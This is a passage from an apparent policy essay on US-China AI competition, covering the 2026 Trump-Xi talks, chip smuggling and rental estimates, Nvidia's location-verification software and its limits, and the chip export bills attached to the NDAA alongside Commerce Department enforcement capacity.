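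This objection weakens the table above, which measures the lead as a single number of months. Losing three months in model quality might matter a lot for finding software flaws but hardly at all for drones, where China's factories matter more. The dilemma remains, because two governments can act as if they were in a race even when there is no finish line.

Other critics think the important race is between companies. In *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China* (2026), Thorbecke writes that Silicon Valley leaders blame China for the race, though the fiercest pressure on them comes from one another. This fits Yglesias's history of the industry, in which OpenAI's founders started it in 2015 because they feared Google would end up owning a dangerous technology, and China had nothing to do with their decision. To the extent that Thorbecke is right, a US law binding every American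 company would relieve much of the pressure without an agreement with Beijing.

Hyams (2026) goes further in *The real AI threat isn't China, it's accelerationism*, arguing that the two countries should make AI safety a shared priority. Xi Jinping visited Washington days later, and the visit gave some indication of how far the two governments were ready to share that priority.

### Might Beijing agree to slow down?

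At that summit in late September, the two governments agreed to hold a regular dialogue on what the White House calls "super intelligence" and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. Neither agreed to slow down. Trump had said beforehand he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China's position was the same. Xi said humans must keep AI under their control. Lee calls the result paradoxical at first glance, since an American president had sided with Beijing against restraint.

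Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Trump said the next day that they had agreed on "joint guardrails", and Bessent said the leaders had also agreed to keep people involved whenever armed forces use AI to make decisions. Beijing's published account is brief and adds little, according to the LessWrong post *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026). The military agreement did not appear in any written statement after the talks, according to Voice of America's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (2026). Even if both sides keep that agreement, it wouldn't delay the training of AI models.

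A better sign came on November 16, when *Qiushi*, the Chinese Communist Party's journal of theory, published an article warning that in an intelligence explosion AI could develop goals at odds with human expectations and threaten human survival. Sheehan calls this the strongest language on the subject to appear in such an authoritative Chinese outlet. The warning is close to the fear that Smith wanted China to have, and Chinese officials can't dismiss it as American propaganda. But the article doesn't call for slowing down, and some readers take it as the journal's own view.

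Chinese companies were meanwhile trying to speed up. Zhipu wants its next model to be "fully self-training", and Tencent's chief AI scientist called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". Thorbecke (2026), in *The AI arms race has a new front*, sees some movement toward caution in China too, saying its AI industry is finding it harder to treat safety as a minor concern. Through November, though, the assumption that China won't slow down had held up.

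Some people building Chinese AI also dislike the race. In *How Chinese AI Radicalizes* (2026), Zhang translates a post by Liu Shengyu, a DeepSeek researcher who expects AI to match him within a year at the work he has spent years mastering. He keeps going because other companies would build the same models if he stopped. Thompson heard the same reasoning in America, and it suggests that Liu might welcome a slowdown that bound everyone. But Liu also writes that he doesn't trust Anthropic or OpenAI to make advanced AI cheap and open to everyone, and he especially doesn't want Anthropic to control the best of it. He is unlikely to trust a slowdown that Anthropic proposes together with tighter limits on the chips he works with.

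## December 2026: smuggling, remote access and the bills before Congress

Chip controls give the United States more time only if they keep Chinese developers from using American technology, and developers have three main ways around the controls. Smugglers can bring banned chips into China, usually through companies in other countries. A Chinese company can also rent chips abroad, for example by sending its work over the internet to a data centre in Malaysia. Or it can make up for missing chips by distillation, which means training its own model on a stronger model's answers.

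### How much gets through

The most useful estimate of smuggling is still IFP's from 2024, that about 4% of American AI chips leak to China. If that share held in 2026, smugglers would bring in the equivalent of about 276,000 B300s (4% of the 6.89 million in IFP's production forecast), compared with the 167,000 that China's own factories were expected to make. The smuggled chips would have about as much computing power as a million H200s, roughly the most that the January 2026 licensing rule allowed. They would also have more than eight times the computing power of the H200s Nvidia sold under licence, which Washington spent the year arguing about.

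The 4% figure is uncertain because successful smugglers leave few records. CSIS's *Mismatch of Strategy and Budgets in AI Chip Export Controls* cites firmer evidence from The Information, a technology news site, which found at least eight smuggling networks with deals worth over $100 million each. Together, those deals come to at least $800 million, enough to buy about 30,000 H200 chips. That is far fewer than IFP's estimate implies, but it counts only the networks that reporters found.

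Renting is harder to measure because the chips never enter China and much of the trade has been legal. In November, Reuters' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) described Chinese AI companies trying to rent more Nvidia chips abroad before Washington tightened the rules, but gave no amount.

There are only opinions about how much distillation has helped Chinese AI developers. On September 8, 2026, three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* (2026). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic restrict it in their terms of use when the aim is to build a competitor. Chinese officials had reportedly defended it in July as a standard technique.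 In Reuters' *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026), an unnamed American official says Washington considers distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers call it one factor among several. Each answer suits the people giving it, and neither is supported by a measurement.

A company that distils a model still needs chips to run the result for its users. It also needs access to the original model, and outsiders can't query a new American model while its developer is testing it in private. A month of testing before release therefore delays the Chinese copy by about a month too. If the American official is right, pre-deployment testing shortens the American lead by less than the length of the testing period.

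### What Huang told the Senate

Nvidia had long maintained that its most advanced chips were not being smuggled into China. On December 3, Jensen Huang told the Senate Banking Committee, "Regretfully, I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it." It was his first public acknowledgement of the smuggling, according to NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026). He insisted that Nvidia had obeyed export law and had never knowingly diverted a chip. He said the smuggling happens well after Nvidia's own sale, among "our customers' customers' customer".

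Senators pressed Huang about Megaspeed, a Singapore-based company that had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed diverted chips to China. Nvidia put the company on a no-sale list in June 2025. Before that, Nvidia tried to check on its shipments and got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes, according to AP's *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026). Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and Huang said Nvidia had found no proof that the company smuggled chips. The Justice Department is still investigating. Nash's *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department has separately restricted seven Asian firms.

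Three days before the hearing, Nvidia announced new checks on neoclouds, the newer cloud companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. Neoclouds outside the United States will have to run Nvidia's free Fleet Intelligence software. The Commerce Department's new remote-access rules concern Southeast Asian countries such as Malaysia and Singapore, but Nvidia will apply them to servers worldwide, according to Martin (2026) in *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling*. The company is also setting up a national security team and will send inspectors to data centres.

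### What a location check can find out

Fleet Intelligence judges where a chip is partly from how long its messages take to arrive, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026). The principle is that no signal travels faster than light, and in optical fibre it covers about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server at a known location sends a chip a question and times the reply, then:

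greatest possible distance = 200 km × round-trip time in milliseconds ÷ 2

A chip that answers in two milliseconds is at most 200 kilometres away. A smuggler can delay the reply to make the chip seem farther away, but can't speed it up. The check must also confirm that the reply came from that chip and not from another one nearby.

CSET puts the accuracy of such methods at about 20 miles at best, according to Voltgrid News' *NVIDIA Location Verification for Non-US Neoclouds* (2026). That is enough to tell Singapore from Shanghai, but not from the Malaysian data centres just across the strait.

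The software has larger gaps than its accuracy. It can't locate a chip that is switched off, and Huang said customers often keep the computers in boxes for weeks or months before setting them up. The software can report such a chip missing, but the chip may already be in China by then. Location also doesn't show who is using a chip. If a Chinese company rents one in Malaysia, the chip's location still matches its paperwork. Nvidia also gave no start date for the requirement, and the software covers only a little over 100,000 chips so far.

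### The three bills

By early December, congressional leaders had agreed to add three chip bills to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) describes the bills, drawing on Bloomberg's reporting.

The AI Overwatch Act would forbid sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other "countries of concern" for at least 18 months. H200s would stay available case by case, but Congress would have 30 days to block a licence. Before approving one, the Commerce Department would have to certify that the sale wouldn't reduce American supply or help unauthorised users reach the chips remotely, according to a July summary from the office of the bill's sponsor, Senator Jim Banks, *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). The bill also targets Chinese companies that use advanced chips in foreign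 data centres. A separate bill that Reuters listed in November, the Remote Access Security Act, would let the department stop companies from renting chips this way.

Trump had already refused to let Nvidia sell Blackwells to China, so the ban would change little at first. But it would prevent him from allowing those sales until about the middle of 2028, so Smith could no longer use them as a test of Trump's China policy. If the final text defines the banned class by a numerical threshold, Nvidia could design a chip just below it, as it did with the A800 and the H20.

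The 30-day window gives Congress a new veto over sales that officials have approved. The veto has a deadline and belongs to elected legislators, which may make it less objectionable to someone worried about vetocracy.

The Chip Security Act would have the Commerce Department require location tracking or inventory monitoring for advanced AI chips sold abroad. This would make a policy like Nvidia's new one mandatory for both Nvidia and its competitors.

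The MATCH Act would restrict the chipmaking equipment that ASML and Japan's Tokyo Electron can sell to China, and give allied governments 150 days to align their own controls. Negotiators dropped an outright ban on servicing restricted machines that Chinese factories already own, but companies such as ASML would need American permission to service them. Servicing matters because SMIC makes its 7-nanometre chips on foreign machines that it can't yet fully replace. The bill is close to what Dean Ball asked Congress for in 2025.

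Nvidia would lose little in the short run, since it already expects no revenue from China. Tight supplies of memory, packaging and factory capacity were also still limiting its production, according to ABC News' *What to know about Nvidia, its chips and US export policy* (2026). That may explain its change of position. Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million lobbying against his GAIN AI Act the year before and now said it supported his legislation. ASML has more to lose, because it expects about a fifth of its 2026 revenue to come from China.

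Tiahrt (2026) opposed including these measures in a defence bill, arguing in *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* that Congress should leave out anything that would harm the American chip industry.

As of December 4, the negotiators had not released the final text, and neither chamber had voted on it. The House had passed its own version of the defence bill on July 22, and Banks had got the AI Overwatch Act into the Senate's version that month. On December 3, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, gave the last approval the three bills needed. Bloomberg expected the text within days. Negotiators had dropped the GAIN AI Act at this stage a year earlier, so the agreement could still fail. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Brendan Steinhauser, who runs an AI safety advocacy group, put the chance that at least a couple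 of the measures would pass at up to 65%.

### Who would enforce them

All three bills would give more work to the Commerce Department, where BIS has fewer than 600 employees and a budget of just under $200 million. The eight smuggling networks in CSIS's account handled at least four times that budget. GAO, Congress's audit office, found that BIS's funded positions rose from 403 in 2013 to 585 in 2024. But the bureau spent most of its recent increases on controls against Russia and a new office for communications technology, and it had no long-term plan for how many people it needs.

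Abundance writers call this a problem of state capacity, meaning the government's ability to do what it has decided to do. IFP's figures show what better enforcement might be worth. In its forecast for 2026, American buyers get the equivalent of 5.17 million B300s, so if smugglers take a share *s* of American output and factories replace what they take:

US advantage = 5.17 ÷ (0.167 + 6.89 × *s*)

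| Share smuggled to China | US advantage in new computing power |
|---|---|
| 4% | 11.7 times |
| 2% | 17 times |
| 1% | 22 times |
| None | 31 times |

If Scott Alexander is right about how much compute extends the American lead, cutting smuggling from 4% to 2% would add two to four months to it. That could offset one of the 60- to 90-day waits that Amodei proposed. Sebastian Mallaby estimates a shorter lead, which would reduce the gain to two to four weeks. Both figures are too high because they ignore chips already installed. Nobody knows how much BIS would have to spend to halve smuggling, but doubling its budget would cost less than 0.2% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in one quarter.

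Suggestions for the bureau go beyond hiring. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI) complains that the bureau's agents enforce the rules with "Google searches and giant spreadsheets", and wants software that can process licence requests and spot odd patterns in supply chains. CNAS (2025), a Washington security think tank, found that the government mostly punishes violations after the chips have gone, when it could be looking for shell companies beforehand.

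In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority*, Grunewald and IFP's Tim Fist (2025) propose that BIS work with chip companies on extra checks. According to Export Compliance Daily (2025), companies would verify customers' addresses, ask how they plan to use the chips, forbid resale by contract, audit distributors and let employees report smuggling anonymously.

Honest buyers would bear some of the burden. Buyers who can't resell old chips recover less of the purchase price when the next generation arrives. Tracking software may be free, but it lets an American supplier, and perhaps American auditors, see what is running in a foreign company's data centre, which some customers will mind more than the price.

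The bureau's weakness already hurts them, though. TTNews' *AI Chip Export Drive Stalls Inside Commerce Department* reports that BIS was processing about a quarter fewer licences because of staff turnover of nearly 20% and reviews that lasted months. Billions of dollars of exports were left waiting for approval, many of them presumably for buyers nobody suspected.

*Conditional Export Controls on AI Chips* proposes a way to reduce both problems. It argues that BIS restricts sales to dozens of countries because it has no good way to distinguish a safe buyer from a smuggler. It therefore recommends looser rules for chips with built-in security features and tighter rules for chips that are easy to smuggle. This is the best abundance argument about enforcement, since a government that can check what happens to a chip doesn't have to forbid so many sales. The proposal works only if the security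 features are hard to defeat, and it does nothing about rentals unless the features also reveal who is using the chip.

More capacity wouldn't solve every problem. Members of Congress have criticised Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over the administration's refusal to add dozens of Chinese companies to a trade blacklist, which wasn't caused by a shortage of staff.

BIS's backlog is also a warning for people who want frontier models to be licensed. Even if Congress set a 30-day limit, an office that kept losing a fifth of its staff would struggle to test a new model properly in that time, and would have to either miss the deadline or approve models it didn't understand.

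### Why the chip bills moved first

Congress had reached no comparable agreement on a frontier-safety law by early December. The chip bills had the advantage of fitting easily into the annual defence bill, because they concern a military rival. Congress has passed that bill every year for more than half a century, and Kraus (2026), in *Latest NDAA Supports AI Safety, Innovation, and China Decoupling*, observes that most successful federal lawmaking on AI since ChatGPT appeared has come through it. Darrell West of Brookings told Marketplace that Trump wants more defence spending and money for the war in Iran, so he will have to sign almost anything the bill contains. The defence bill can include safety measures too, since Kraus counts AI safety among the subjects that the previous one changed.

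The Nvidia investigations made the chip bills urgent. In November, House Speaker Mike Johnson saw a "developing consensus" for limiting exports, and Scott endorsed the bills for the first time on the day of Huang's hearing. Alarm can't fully explain this support, because the Hugging Face attack in July was also alarming, yet it led to calls for a safety law but no agreement to pass one.

The chip bills were also politically easier than a safety law along the lines Amodei proposed. Banks presented his bill as a way to reinforce Trump's policy and win "an AI race with the Chinese Communist Party", and Elizabeth Warren, the senior Democrat on Scott's committee, supports all three bills. A safety law would restrict American developers, and Trump has dismissed efforts to constrain them as a gift to China. The chip bills also build on a licensing system that has existed since 2022, whereas for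 a safety law Congress would have to decide from scratch who may stop an American model and on what evidence.
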